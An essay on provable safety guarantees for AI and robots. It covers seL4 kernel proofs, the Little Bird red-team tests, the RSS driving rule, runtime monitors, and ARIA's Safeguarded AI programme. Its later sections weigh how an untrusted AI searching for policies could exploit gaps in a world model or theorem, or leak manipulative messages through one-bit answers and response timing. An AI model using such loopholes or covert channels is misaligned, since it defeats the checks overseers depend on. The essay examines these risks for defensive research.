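Capucci and Myers also give a rule for moving between levels of detail. If a coarse model is safe, and every step in a detailed model corresponds to a step in the coarse one, the detailed model is safe too. A model that records only which of ten aisles each person is in has 10¹⁰ joint positions instead of 10²⁰. Dalrymple's idea of modelling a city by the flows across its boundaries would need a rule of this kind. But the paper, which ARIA funded, is entirely theoretical and leaves both implementation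 and the extension to supermartingale certificates for future work.

### What splitting has achieved so far

Žikelić and colleagues tested splitting on a robot-like task in which an agent had to cross a three-by-three grid of rooms without touching the walls, while random noise disturbed its movements. Their program failed to learn a certified policy for the whole journey. They then divided the journey into trips between neighbouring or nearby rooms and gave the program four hours for each. For the trips where it succeeded, the certificates guaranteed probabilities between 57.7% and 75.1% of arriving without hitting a wall. Three of these trips formed a route from start to finish, with a guaranteed probability of 33.0% for the whole route.

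That is a poor guarantee for one agent on a flat floor, where the model has only two dimensions. In the simulated runs the paper shows, the agent never touched a wall, so the bounds seem much looser than the actual performance. They also cover arrival as well as safety, and a boundary rule needs only safety. Still, multiplying the guarantees for separate trips lowers the combined guarantee, so each trip would have to reach about 98.3% for three trips to reach 95%.

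*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes neural certificates for systems that move continuously under random noise. Its method found certificates for random processes with three to five dimensions, where an earlier method found no valid ones. The same work trained controllers for four systems, including a noisy version of a well-known chaotic system with three dimensions. All four received certificates for reaching their target safely with probability at least 95%, which matches the 5% limit in the robot example, and in simulation they succeeded every time. But ten people on a floor have twenty position coordinates, or forty with their speeds, so a model of one busy room already has several times as many dimensions as any system in these experiments.

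Splitting also requires a formal specification for each part, and some parts don't have one. A robot's camera software is supposed to recognise people, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a person. Dalrymple and colleagues point to work by Seshia and others on inferring such specifications automatically, and on defining safety for the whole vehicle or robot instead of its vision system. In the aisle, the signal light avoids this problem because the gate's controller doesn't need to recognise anybody.

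### Rules that compare runs

The check takes more computation when a rule compares what happens in different runs. A 5% limit is formally a hyperproperty, a rule about the whole set of runs, but the one-step test keeps the computation small. A limit on harm relative to doing nothing is harder to check because, as the flu example showed, the verifier has to make the comparison separately for each distribution in the credal set.

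The verifier could save effort by subtracting the lowest risk without the AI (1%, in a mild year) from the highest risk with it (3.1%, in a bad year). This gives a sound upper bound of 2.1 percentage points on the increase in risk, but the true maximum is 0.5. The verifier would therefore reject an acceptable policy if the limit were between 0.5 and 2.1 points.

To get 0.5, the verifier has to keep track of which kind of year it is in both calculations. That is easy with two kinds of year, but much harder when the unknown is something like how each person in the building moves, which the AI's actions may also change. Security rules such as non-interference go further by comparing pairs of individual runs, and two copies of the floor with ten people have 10⁴⁰ joint positions.

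### Policies that are neural networks

So far the verifier has been able to read off what a policy does in each situation, but if the policy is a neural network, the verifier has to work out the network's possible outputs. Much of the difficulty comes from the network's units, each of which switches between a few simple rules depending on its input. The certificate networks in Giacobbe and colleagues' default set-up had thirteen hidden units with three rules each, giving up to 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, combinations. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but the worst case grows exponentially with the number of units, and language models have millions.

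A direct proof about everything a large language model might do is therefore far beyond these methods. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require one, because in their framework it is enough to verify the system's output, such as a delivery plan or a piece of code, without understanding the network that produced it. They also suggest replacing networks with ordinary software where possible, perhaps written by an AI.

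For a robot that has to react continuously, the engineers can put a simple controller between the network and the wheels. The network outputs a movement, and the controller carries it out only if the robot could still stop in time. The verifier then has to prove the limit for every movement the controller allows. Mallik and Žikelić's method includes proofs of this kind, called demonic because they treat the actions as if an adversary chose them. The size of the network no longer matters, and the proof still holds after the developers retrain the network.

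The drawback is that the restrictions must make every permitted action safe, including the most foolish one. A robot can meet this requirement by keeping enough distance to brake, which only slows it down somewhat. An AI that writes software for a power grid or designs new drugs would need an equivalent rule for its outputs, and engineers would have to find one that still lets it do useful work.

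## Separation properties already proved for software and vehicles

Engineers in two fields have found rules that are strict enough to prove and still leave the system useful. Computer scientists have proved that an operating system stops programs from tampering with one another or reading one another's secrets. Researchers on self-driving cars have proved that a car that keeps a certain distance cannot run into the car in front. These proofs are the nearest things to a proved boundary, though neither is about people's bodies.

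### A kernel that keeps programs apart

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and each program's access to memory. A bug in it can let any program access the memory of any other. seL4 is a microkernel, or minimal kernel, with about 10,000 lines of C code. In 2009, its developers at the Australian research centre NICTA proved that the code does only what a formal specification of the kernel allows. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the proof has about 480,000 lines and took 11 person-years, and that the team worked for another nine person-years on improving its tools.

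A kernel can match its specification and still let programs interfere with one another, if the specification allows it. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), Sewell, Winwood and colleagues ruled out interference through unauthorized changes to data. Engineers sort everything in the machine into components and draw a graph whose arrows record what each component may do to another, such as read its memory or send it a message. The *integrity* theorem shows that a component can change only what the graph allows. Eight rules define the permitted changes to the kernel's own objects. For example, a component may change itself, and it may deliver a message to a component that is waiting for one if the graph has a "send" arrow between them. A second theorem, *authority confinement*, shows that no component covered by the proof can gain permissions beyond those in the graph.

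Suppose the worker's insulin pump runs on seL4. One component controls the dose, and another handles the radio. The access policy lets the dose controller send readings to the radio, so that she can see them on her phone, and allows no other communication between the two. The integrity theorem then guarantees that no radio message or bug in the radio software can change the dose controller's data.

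Integrity therefore corresponds to a ban on inward crossings. The integrity rule compares the machine's state before and after a step, so a forbidden change counts however predictable it was, and a reviewer can judge it from a single history. Infiltration, by contrast, is zero for a poisoning that is certain to happen.

The counterpart for outward crossings is *confidentiality*. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a version of non-interference, the security rule that compares two runs. Suppose two states of the machine look the same to one component, to every component that may send it information, and to the scheduler, which decides which component runs next. After the machine runs for the same number of steps from each state, the results still look the same to the first component. In the pump, the radio can therefore learn nothing about a stored medical history unless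 the graph lets that information reach it.

The integrity and confinement proofs took 10,500 lines and about ten person-months. The information-flow proof took 27,756 lines and about 51 person-months, even though it could build on the integrity result. Nearly half of that time went into making the kernel's specification more precise. To ensure the theorem held for the C code, the team had to remove every open choice whose result a program could see, because non-interference can fail once somebody fills in a loose specification, as with the insulin pump. This suggests that rules that compare runs take considerably more work to prove, even for a small system.

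The work also revealed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a component that deletes its own reference may be able to detect whether another component still holds one. The team closed this channel by requiring a spare reference that no component can delete. To deal with device interrupts, they required engineers to switch off all except the timer's.

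### Secrets that leak through time

The 2013 theorem assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly are correct, and that no device writes directly to memory. Later work extended the proofs to the compiled program on one family of processors, which removed the assumption about the compiler for those processors.

The theorem doesn't cover timing channels, in which a program learns something from how long an operation takes. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If one program pushes another's data out of the cache, the second program takes longer to read that data again, and the delay can reveal what the first was doing. Murray and colleagues stated that such channels certainly existed in seL4, and left it to engineers to limit them by other means.

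The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, showed how serious this kind of leak could be. Modern processors guess which instructions will come next and run them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the data it touched stay in the cache. An attacker who causes a wrong guess that involves a secret can then work out the secret by timing memory reads. The processor still gives correct results, so a hardware model that records only results doesn't capture the leak.

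The seL4 theorem remained true after Spectre because, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, the seL4 verification has no concept of time and so does not cover timing channels. But a customer who had heard only that seL4 was "proved confidential" could still have lost secrets. Murray and colleagues had described a similar possible gap, in which somebody moves the kernel to a processor with extra registers (tiny memory slots) and forgets to clear them between programs. One program could then leave data there for the next, and the proof might still go through because the model has no such registers.

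The proposed remedy is *time protection*, operating-system mechanisms that stop programs from passing information through caches and similar hardware. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, 2023) formalised these mechanisms so that they could be linked to the earlier information-flow proofs. The method treats the hardware state that affects timing as another place where a program might store information, so it does not need to predict exact running times. It relies on processors that let the operating system reset or divide that state.

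### Attacking a helicopter in flight

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether proofs like these help in practice. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 2013, before the rebuild, hackers hired by DARPA compromised the Little Bird so thoroughly that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

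The engineers then put seL4 underneath the software on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the flight. The critical programs ran in one partition, and an ordinary Linux system with the camera software ran in another. DARPA then gave the hackers the source code, six weeks and full control of the Linux partition. They could destroy the camera software but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a mission in Arizona while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. Two test pilots were on board, according to DARPA, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

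The tests are valuable because they could have exposed a false assumption, which the proofs could not. But Fisher and colleagues say that the programme assumed correct hardware and concentrated on remote attacks, and six weeks without a break-in does not show that none is possible. Most of the software was also unverified. Klein and colleagues say that the approach works where the arrangement of components is enough to enforce the property, and that it becomes less useful if the arrangement changes during operation or if too much depends on large trusted components.

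A perfectly isolated camera system could still send false data through its permitted channel, so the mission software has to check what it receives. Sending false data this way is like manipulating a person through her eyes and ears. Engineers can write a check for the helicopter, for example by rejecting any camera position more than 50 metres from the satellite position. Nobody knows how to write a similar check for the sentences a person hears.

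### A distance rule that assigns blame

Car companies cannot establish safety through test driving alone. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, estimate that showing a car to be a thousand times safer would take 30 billion miles of driving. Any change to the driving software would mean driving those miles again.

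Researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, propose a rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It requires that a car never *cause* an accident, rather than never have one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

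For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum distance is

d = max( 0, v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B) ),

where v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the front car, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its hardest acceleration, b is the gentlest braking it may use in an emergency, and B is the front car's hardest braking. The formula assumes the worst on both sides. The front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up for the whole response time and then brakes as gently as the rule allows.

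Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 1 second, the hardest acceleration is 3 m/s², the gentlest braking is 4 m/s² and the hardest braking is 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 metres and reaches 23 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s², it then needs 23²/8 = 66.1 metres to stop. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The rear car must therefore stay at least 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres behind.

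If the gap is smaller than this, the rear car has to start braking at b or harder within its response time. The front car may move freely as long as it doesn't brake harder than B, so the rear car is responsible for avoiding a collision. When two cars approach each other in the same lane, they share the responsibility.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and physical motion, that cars following this rule do not collide. (They print the second term without ρ², which makes no difference when the response time is 1 second.) The proof depends on a condition that stays true throughout the drive:

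x₁ + v₁²/(2b) ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2B),

where x₁ and x₂ are the cars' positions. In words, if both cars braked now, the rear car would stop before reaching the place where the front car stops. This works like a certificate, since one line covers every combination of speeds and distances. Strauss and Mitsch also derived monitors from the model that check, during a drive or a simulation, whether the cars are still behaving as the proof assumes.

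The numbers in the formula are partly social choices. If the rear car had to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the distance would fall from 62.6 metres to 29.6. At 20 m/s, 62.6 metres is a gap of more than three seconds, longer than many drivers leave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worry that an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and block traffic, so they want companies to settle the values with regulators. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as forbidding aggressive driving while permitting assertive driving, and what counts as aggressive depends on the society.

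RSS limits only the car's own conduct, like the narrower version of the boundary rule. If a drunk driver hits a car that is following RSS, that car has still complied. The Mobileye paper aims for zero accidents only when every driver follows RSS. Under its model, a car should also be careful enough to compensate for other drivers' "reasonable" mistakes, and somebody has to decide which mistakes are reasonable.

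The proofs also need a safe starting point. Strauss and Mitsch assume that the cars begin at a safe distance, so their theorem gives no guarantee if a third car cuts in 30 metres ahead. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) proves that a car with a neural controller avoids collisions on a single lane, but only from starting positions where a crash can be avoided.

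RSS can be combined with a limit on what information leaves the car. In *Hermes Seal* (2026), a car produces a cryptographic proof that it is keeping the RSS distance from a stop sign, without revealing its exact speed, location or sensor data. At 30 miles per hour with a one-second response time, that distance is 25.6 metres. Another car or a regulator could check compliance without tracking the driver.

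### Interfaces that nobody designed

| | Program on seL4 | Car under RSS | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted ways in | Listed in the permission graph | None, since any contact is a collision | Eyes, ears, nose, mouth and skin, with no complete list of what can pass |
| What the proof has to track | Kernel objects and memory | Two positions and two speeds | Depends on the harm, from position to body chemistry |
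| What keeps others out | The kernel, which controls every access | Distance | Skin, distance and other people's restraint |
| Remedy for a dangerous route | Switch it off | Leave a larger gap | Limit what reaches it, since she still has to breathe |

The car rule applies to people almost unchanged where the danger is a moving machine. For a warehouse robot, the worker replaces the front car, and a limit on her walking speed replaces the limit on the car's braking. The three-metre rule in the warehouse comes from the same kind of calculation as the 62.6 metres. That kind of calculation also works for a delivery robot on a pavement, provided its sensors detect the people around it.

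Software separation protects people wherever crossing a boundary requires going through an engineered device. Fisher and colleagues report that in 2011 Jerome Radcliff showed he could wirelessly hack his own insulin pump and make it deliver the wrong dose. Pacemakers, electronic door locks and hospital records also have interfaces that engineers can list and restrict. The digital boundaries of homes and institutions may therefore be easier to verify than the boundaries of bodies, although an institution's legal and social boundaries remain hard to define.

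seL4 also has something close to a boundary protocol. A program can use an object only if it holds a *capability*, a token that names the object and lists what the holder may do with it. Programs cannot forge these tokens, and the kernel checks them. The kernel never has to ask whether someone obtained a token by threats or persuasion, as engineers would have to ask about a patient's consent. Some trusted components also need more authority than the integrity theorem permits. In Sewell and colleagues' example of a terminal that switches between two secret networks, the component that does the switching can reach both, so engineers have to verify its behaviour separately.

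The direct analogy fails for the body's other interfaces. The seL4 team could treat every unauthorised change as a violation because a computer works well without any. A body constantly absorbs heat and chemicals that nobody has authorised, so engineers have to use exposure limits instead, which require knowing what each substance does to people. Builders used asbestos for decades before its dangers were widely understood. A complete list of routes into the body is also too much to expect, since no one designed the body and even seL4's own developers could overlook channels in fewer than 9,000 lines of code.

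### Making such proofs cheaper

In the current thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann cites HACMS and seL4 as evidence that verified components can withstand determined attackers. She adds that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. seL4 needed about 48 lines of proof for each line of code. Even if effort grew only in proportion to code size, a million-line system would need 48 million lines of proof and about 1,100 person-years. ARIA is betting that AI agents can do most of this work. It has moved £18 million set aside for training models into verification tools, and the programme's first applications are in cybersecurity.

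Conventional automation can already prove many of the statements needed to verify small vehicle models. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a tool for building shields, which are safety controllers that block unsafe actions. Its case studies produced 32 statements to prove in KeYmaera X. The prover handled 27 of them automatically or with a trivial hint, and the rest would take an experienced user less than an hour each. These problems are much smaller than verifying a kernel, so they provide little evidence of how far automation can scale.

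Proofs also need maintenance. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) reports re-proving the properties of a vehicle model from scratch because recent versions of KeYmaera X no longer include several proof commands that the original proofs used. The new proofs follow the same overall structure. An untrusted AI is well suited to this kind of repair, since the theorem stays the same and the prover rejects any mistake.

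A prover can check an AI's proof, but not whether the theorem the AI chose rests on true assumptions. If an AI assumed that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8, the required distance in the example would shrink from 62.6 metres to 54.3, and the prover would still accept the proof. A car following at 54.3 metres could then hit a front car that brakes at 8 m/s².

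## Whether a proof about a model protects people in the world

The braking figure in the car example is one number that engineers can measure on a test track. A boundary proof for a person would rest on many more assumptions, some about things nobody has measured. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI think this gap between model and world defeats the approach, or at least removes most of its appeal.

### A working computer and a safe landing

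In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson predicted that any proof about an AI system in the physical world will hold only for a rough approximation of that world, and probably only for a short time. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal tools to check the design of its landing computer, but they did not prove anything about the landing itself, which also depended on a parachute, rocket engines and the Martian weather.

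Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), where she agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. But a model can leave out nearly everything and still give a true bound, as long as it allows for everything that might happen. Such a model is called a *sound overapproximation*. For example, "the temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody knows the temperature. The warehouse model works this way, since it allows for a worker taking any path at up to 1.5 metres per second.

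Dickson also accuses the field of promising failure rates of zero. That may be true of its boldest advocates, but Dalrymple and colleagues ask for quantitative guarantees, and a proof that the failure rate is at most 1% would qualify.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model only replaces the original problem with that of showing that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. But the replacement is worthwhile if the new problem is easier. For example, it is easier to establish how fast people walk than that a neural network will never steer into them. Whether the same is true of a boundary property depends on what its model has to contain.

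### A virus at a cell membrane

Critics most often use the example of a DNA synthesis machine that comes with a proof that its products are safe. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body for years.

Ammann's answer is effectively a boundary property at the scale of a cell. She says that to show a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether the pair could let the virus in. Each check covers a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If the virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds on their surfaces, this takes 30,000 checks and doesn't require simulating a body. Because the model is conservative, the test would reject some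 useful things, such as certain gene therapies.

This argument is attractive because it uses the boundary to leave out nearly all of human biology, but it is sound only if entry always depends on one pair of proteins. The herpes simplex virus needs four of its proteins to enter a cell, so a program that checks them one at a time could miss the virus. Some toxins do their damage from outside the cell. Ammann acknowledges that her scheme is beyond current capabilities.

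Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the DNA proposal, said in a comment under Ammann's reply that he had something simpler in mind. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. The world model would then need to cover only one machine, and people would handle the biology. The drawback is that nobody could make a new sequence until the board approved it.

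### Everyone, every route, and the present moment

A boundary property protects people only if its model contains every person the system can reach, every way it can harm them, and the present state of the world as read from sensors.

If the engineers model only the twenty workers on the payroll, the proof doesn't cover a driver's child who wanders in through the loading bay. They can avoid this by assuming that every part of the floor is occupied unless a camera shows it to be empty. That protects people nobody expected, but the robot will have to slow down at every blind corner.

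Unknown routes to harm are harder to allow for. A model that contains only positions and speeds assigns poisoning zero probability, so the verifier will approve a robot whose lithium battery can overheat and fill a closed aisle with toxic gas. The nearest equivalent to treating unseen floor as occupied is to limit everything the robot emits, including heat, sound, radiation and chemicals, whatever effect it might have on people. This is practical for a sealed machine but not for a chemical plant.

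Dickson objects that a proof needs complete data on initial conditions, which nobody can collect for a human body. In 2024 Google researchers mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data came to 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replies that only a deterministic model needs complete data and a bound is often enough.

In the warehouse, the robot needs 2.85 metres to stop before a worker reaches it, and it brakes when the camera puts her three metres away. If the camera can misplace her by 20 centimetres, she may be only 2.8 metres away at that point, and the proof fails. If the image is also a tenth of a second old, the gap may have shrunk by another 35 centimetres. The engineers can restore the proof without knowing her exact position by making the robot brake at 3.4 metres.

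If a camera fails to detect a person at all, keeping a greater distance from detected people doesn't correct the error, so the engineers would need a limit on how often this happens. davidad's 2022 draft would use a large ensemble of estimators to infer the state of the world, which makes it harder to deceive the system by tampering with one of them. But estimators trained on similar pictures may all fail to recognise someone in an unusual costume.

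People also differ in what can harm them. A trace of peanut dust is harmless to most workers but could kill one with a severe allergy. The model must therefore either assume that everyone is as sensitive as the most sensitive person or record who has which allergy.

Ammann says that guaranteed-safe methods suit domains that science understands well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She thinks they work less well when the outcome depends on what individual people do and averaging over large numbers doesn't help. This makes boundaries a difficult case, because a boundary property is about each person separately, while a grid model can treat a million households as one total. The exceptions are cases like the warehouse, where a simple physical limit covers everything an individual might do.

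### How much uncertainty to allow

Dalrymple once made Dickson's objection himself. In the comments under his 2022 draft, he says he used to criticise the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the ground that the map is not the territory. By then he thought good enough maps were plausible, though probably only with credal sets, which would let a model represent ignorance.

In one commenter's restatement, people build a model they can understand and interpret it conservatively, as a set of models that "hopefully contains something pretty close to reality". A policy passes only if it does well under all of them, in the hope that a dangerous policy will always fail under at least one. Probabilities are still necessary because a test based only on the worst case would reject every policy. For example, physics allows all the air in a room to drift into one corner and suffocate the people inside,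 but this is so improbable that a verifier should be able to disregard it.

The difficulty is choosing the size of the set. Suppose twenty workers are spread at random over a floor of 2,000 square metres, and the robot may move only when nobody is within its stopping distance. Ignoring the walls, the faster the model allows people to move, the less the robot can do:

| Fastest speed allowed for a worker | Distance the robot must keep | Share of the time it may move |
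|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk | 2.85 m | 77% |
| 4 m/s, a run | 5.6 m | 36% |
| 10 m/s, an Olympic sprint | 12.2 m | 0.5% |

The model in the first row excludes anyone who runs to answer a phone call, while the one in the last row includes nearly everyone but leaves the robot useless.

The engineers can do better by using a probability. Suppose they assume that a worker runs in at most one in 10,000 encounters with the robot, and that there are 50 encounters in a shift. Then the robot can keep the short distance, and the chance that anyone runs near it is at most 0.5% per shift. Dalrymple hopes that combining worst cases and probabilities in this way will leave room for useful policies while excluding dangerous ones.

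However, the engineers need evidence for the figure of one in 10,000. If nobody runs in N observed encounters, the true rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. The engineers would therefore need to watch 30,000 encounters, or 600 shifts, without seeing anyone run. To support a rate of one in a million, they would need 60,000 shifts. This is the same limit on testing that made proof attractive. But the measurements describe people, so the engineers can reuse them when the robot's software changes, unless workers start to behave differently around the new robot. An average rate can also hide events that make everybody run at once, such as a fire alarm, so the robot needs a separate rule to stop when the alarm sounds.

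The same commenter told Dalrymple that most of the work lay in finding sets of this kind, and that if the idea was right, it should be possible to show this with a toy example. Dalrymple agreed and said it was on his list of things to demonstrate. The table above is not such an example because nobody in it is trying to get around the model.

### Monitors and backup controllers

Monitoring during operation can also make up for a rough model. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The team used three extra springs to approximate the soft rubber of the bat, which was the hardest part to model. The approximation has no proven error limit, but a monitor could compare the ball's real path with the predicted one and switch to a simpler controller if they diverged.

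One version of this design, called *black-box simplex*, also makes verification easier. The verifier has to prove only that the simple controller could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two, rather than that the advanced controller is safe for a whole shift. In the warehouse, the simple controller brakes, which takes 2.85 metres. The gap between robot and worker can shrink by 35 centimetres in one step, which lasts a tenth of a second. If the gap is 3.3 metres, the advanced controller may take another step, because the gap will still be at least 2.95 metres. At 2.95 metres, another step could leave only 2.6, so the simple controller takes over at once. Each check looks ahead a fraction of a second, and repeating it covers all 288,000 steps of the shift.

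Even with a monitor, safety still depends on the model's assumption that workers move no faster than 1.5 metres per second. If the monitor sees a worker start to run at 4 metres per second when she is six metres away, the robot can stop in time. If she starts at five metres, the robot will still be moving at 0.3 metres per second when she reaches it. A monitor can therefore prevent contact only if the assumption fails while the robot still has time to stop.

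A runtime monitor has to measure the quantity that goes wrong. A camera won't detect gas, and a gas detector won't detect a chemical it wasn't built for. Some systems also have no safe state to fall back on. A controller that runs a hospital's ventilation can't shut down whenever the monitor finds a problem. A backup also can't remove a poison from people who have already breathed it.

Hatfield-Dodds replied under Ammann's post that he favours monitoring, but that anybody who trusted the guarantee would see no use for it. This would be right if the guarantee were unconditional, but the proof shows that people are safe if the model's assumptions hold, and a monitor checks some of those assumptions.

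Hatfield-Dodds objected more persuasively that advocates use closed, scientifically well-understood domains to argue that the programme is feasible, but argue for its importance from the need for guarantees on near-future AI in general. Boundary preservation has this problem too. A warehouse robot is the easy case, but nobody expects one to cause human extinction. Ammann's answer is that many narrow applications, such as secure power grids and water supplies, would together make it harder for a hostile AI or person to cause a catastrophe. Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and said that he would love to see a demonstration project. Another commenter thought the label was unfair to a proposal less than a year old.

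Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-proof hardware. These can show that nobody has swapped the software, but they don't detect worn brakes. If the robot's braking weakens from 2 to 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 3.7 metres to stop instead of 2.85, and its signature is still valid. Dickson is right that physical guarantees need continuing inspections, though lifts and aircraft already need them.

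### A capable searcher

The warehouse model can contain mistakes that never matter because the robot has no reason to find them. Dalrymple's larger plan uses a powerful AI to search for policies, and the same commenter on his 2022 draft raised two worries about it. The comment uses a standard AI safety puzzle in which an AI must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical cell by cell, with no other major effect on the world. The plan is to write the task as a mathematical statement and have an untrusted AI search for a policy and a proof.

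The first worry is that finding such a policy is essentially the task of building and aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the theorem leaves the hard part unsolved. Dalrymple's answers come from questions he posed and answered himself in the same comment section. He accepts that his plan includes something like an AGI at the policy-search stage, but he says that formal specifications and model-checking keep it directed at the right objective. He also accepts that the plan avoids the central problem, if that problem is to build a system to which humanity could defer forever. He intended the plan as a stopgap that something more ambitious would have to follow.

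That is a reasonable answer if the verifier can check the policy the AI finds. The AI doing the search then doesn't need to be aligned, because the verifier rejects a bad proof whatever its source. But the whole difficulty is then in the world model and the specification, which is where Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds locate it.

The other worry is that an AI capable of finding the policy could also exploit weaknesses in the theorem. Dalrymple's main defence is to use algorithms in which a clever AI can affect only how fast the answer arrives, not whether it is correct. This protects the proof, but it doesn't stop a policy from exploiting something missing from the model.

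This can happen even if the searcher is not hostile. Suppose the robot makes deliveries faster when its battery runs hot, and the model omits the gas that a hot battery can release. If only 1% of the policies that pass the check would overheat the battery, engineers who picked a passing policy at random would face a 1% risk. A search for the fastest passing policy will probably find one of the dangerous ones, because overheating the battery speeds up deliveries and the check doesn't account for the gas.

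Dalrymple considered the possibility that an AI might work out how the real laws of physics differ from the model's and exploit the difference. He guessed that there were few such exploitable differences, because existing data mostly do not settle the open questions in physics, even for a very capable reasoner. Ammann similarly limits her claims to systems that cannot discover new physical principles by computation alone. But an AI could harm people without new physics, by using a lethal molecule that obeys all the known laws and that no toxicologist has tested. The model therefore has to assume that every untested molecule could be lethal.

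Dalrymple's method of posing problems with a single acceptable answer also limits what the AI can communicate, because it can only answer or decline, which is at most one bit of choice. A critic under Ammann's post asked how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another reader suggested treating people as safe from any manipulation that uses fewer than N bits, and restricting them to N uses of the system. Nobody knows what N should be. English prose carries roughly one bit per letter, so a thousand one-bit answers could in principle carry a message of about a thousand letters, which is longer than many effective pieces of propaganda. The AI could send more by varying how long it takes to answer, unless engineers fix the response time too. Still, this is one of the few proposals that would give a verifier a measurable quantity at the boundary of a mind, the number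 of bits that reach the person.

### Two workshops

In 2024 a small group of researchers tried to turn boundaries into usable mathematics. Chris Lakin described the effort in a newsletter with the same title as his dialogue with Dalrymple, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop, held on 10–12 February, had thirteen participants, including Dalrymple, Critch, Garrabrant, Demski, Miyazono and Jeff Beck, who later co-wrote the algorithm that finds boundaries in data. The Foresight Institute, the Long Term Future Fund and a private donor, Blake Borgeson, funded the workshop. The blogger Scott Alexander also gave Lakin's team $40,000 for boundary projects and workshops.

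The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop followed in Berkeley in April, with many category theorists, mathematicians who study how structures fit together. Dalrymple could not attend. The organisers wanted participants to agree on definitions concrete enough to build on. Much of the discussion grew out of Nathaniel Virgo's talk on the good regulator theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that anything that controls a system well must behave as if it contained a model of that system. A small group then went through the talk word by word to work out which mathematical object should represent each term.

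*Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (Topos Institute, 2024) proposes David Jaz Myers's "double categorical systems theory" as the natural framework for boundaries. The theory describes systems by their interfaces and has two kinds of arrows. One kind connects systems, such as a robot and a worker sharing an aisle. The other compares systems, such as a detailed model of the aisle and a coarse one. A boundary specification needs both because it must combine many people's boundaries and mean the same thing in models with different levels of detail. Two years later, Myers and Matteo Capucci published their assume-guarantee rule, which would be useful for boundaries but works for any property.

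Participants also distinguished two meanings of "boundary". A membrane separates a body from its surroundings, while a "viability regime" is the range of conditions in which the body keeps working. A needle crosses the membrane but may not take the patient outside the viable range, and a cold room can take the patient outside that range without crossing the membrane. Miyazono, who moderated, came away with an open problem that any large modelling project would face. When two groups of scientists build separate models, it is unclear whether someone can define a violation in one and be confident of recognising the same violation in the other.

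The workshops produced write-ups and better questions. Dalrymple had hoped they would help Critch write down boundary protocols, which a verifier would still need. Afterwards the organisers were looking for money to continue.

### ARIA's programme

ARIA backed the wider design, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million, compared with the $40,000 grant for boundaries. The original plan had three parts: a language and tools for world models, specifications and proofs; machine-learning research to train AI systems to use them; and applications in areas such as energy and supply chains. The programme's first thesis, in early 2024, left open which kind of harm the specifications should rule out.

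In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, just before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same trend. He expected commercial models to acquire most of the skills he needed without his help, and thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they should stop, he quickly agreed. ARIA put the £18 million set aside for this part into the tools instead.

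This decision bears on Dickson's prediction that AI would help with proofs but might come too late to help with the harder work of modelling and specification. The progress that persuaded Dalrymple was mostly in software tasks, so it supports the expectation that AI will find proofs but is much weaker evidence that AI can help write a sound model of a building full of people.

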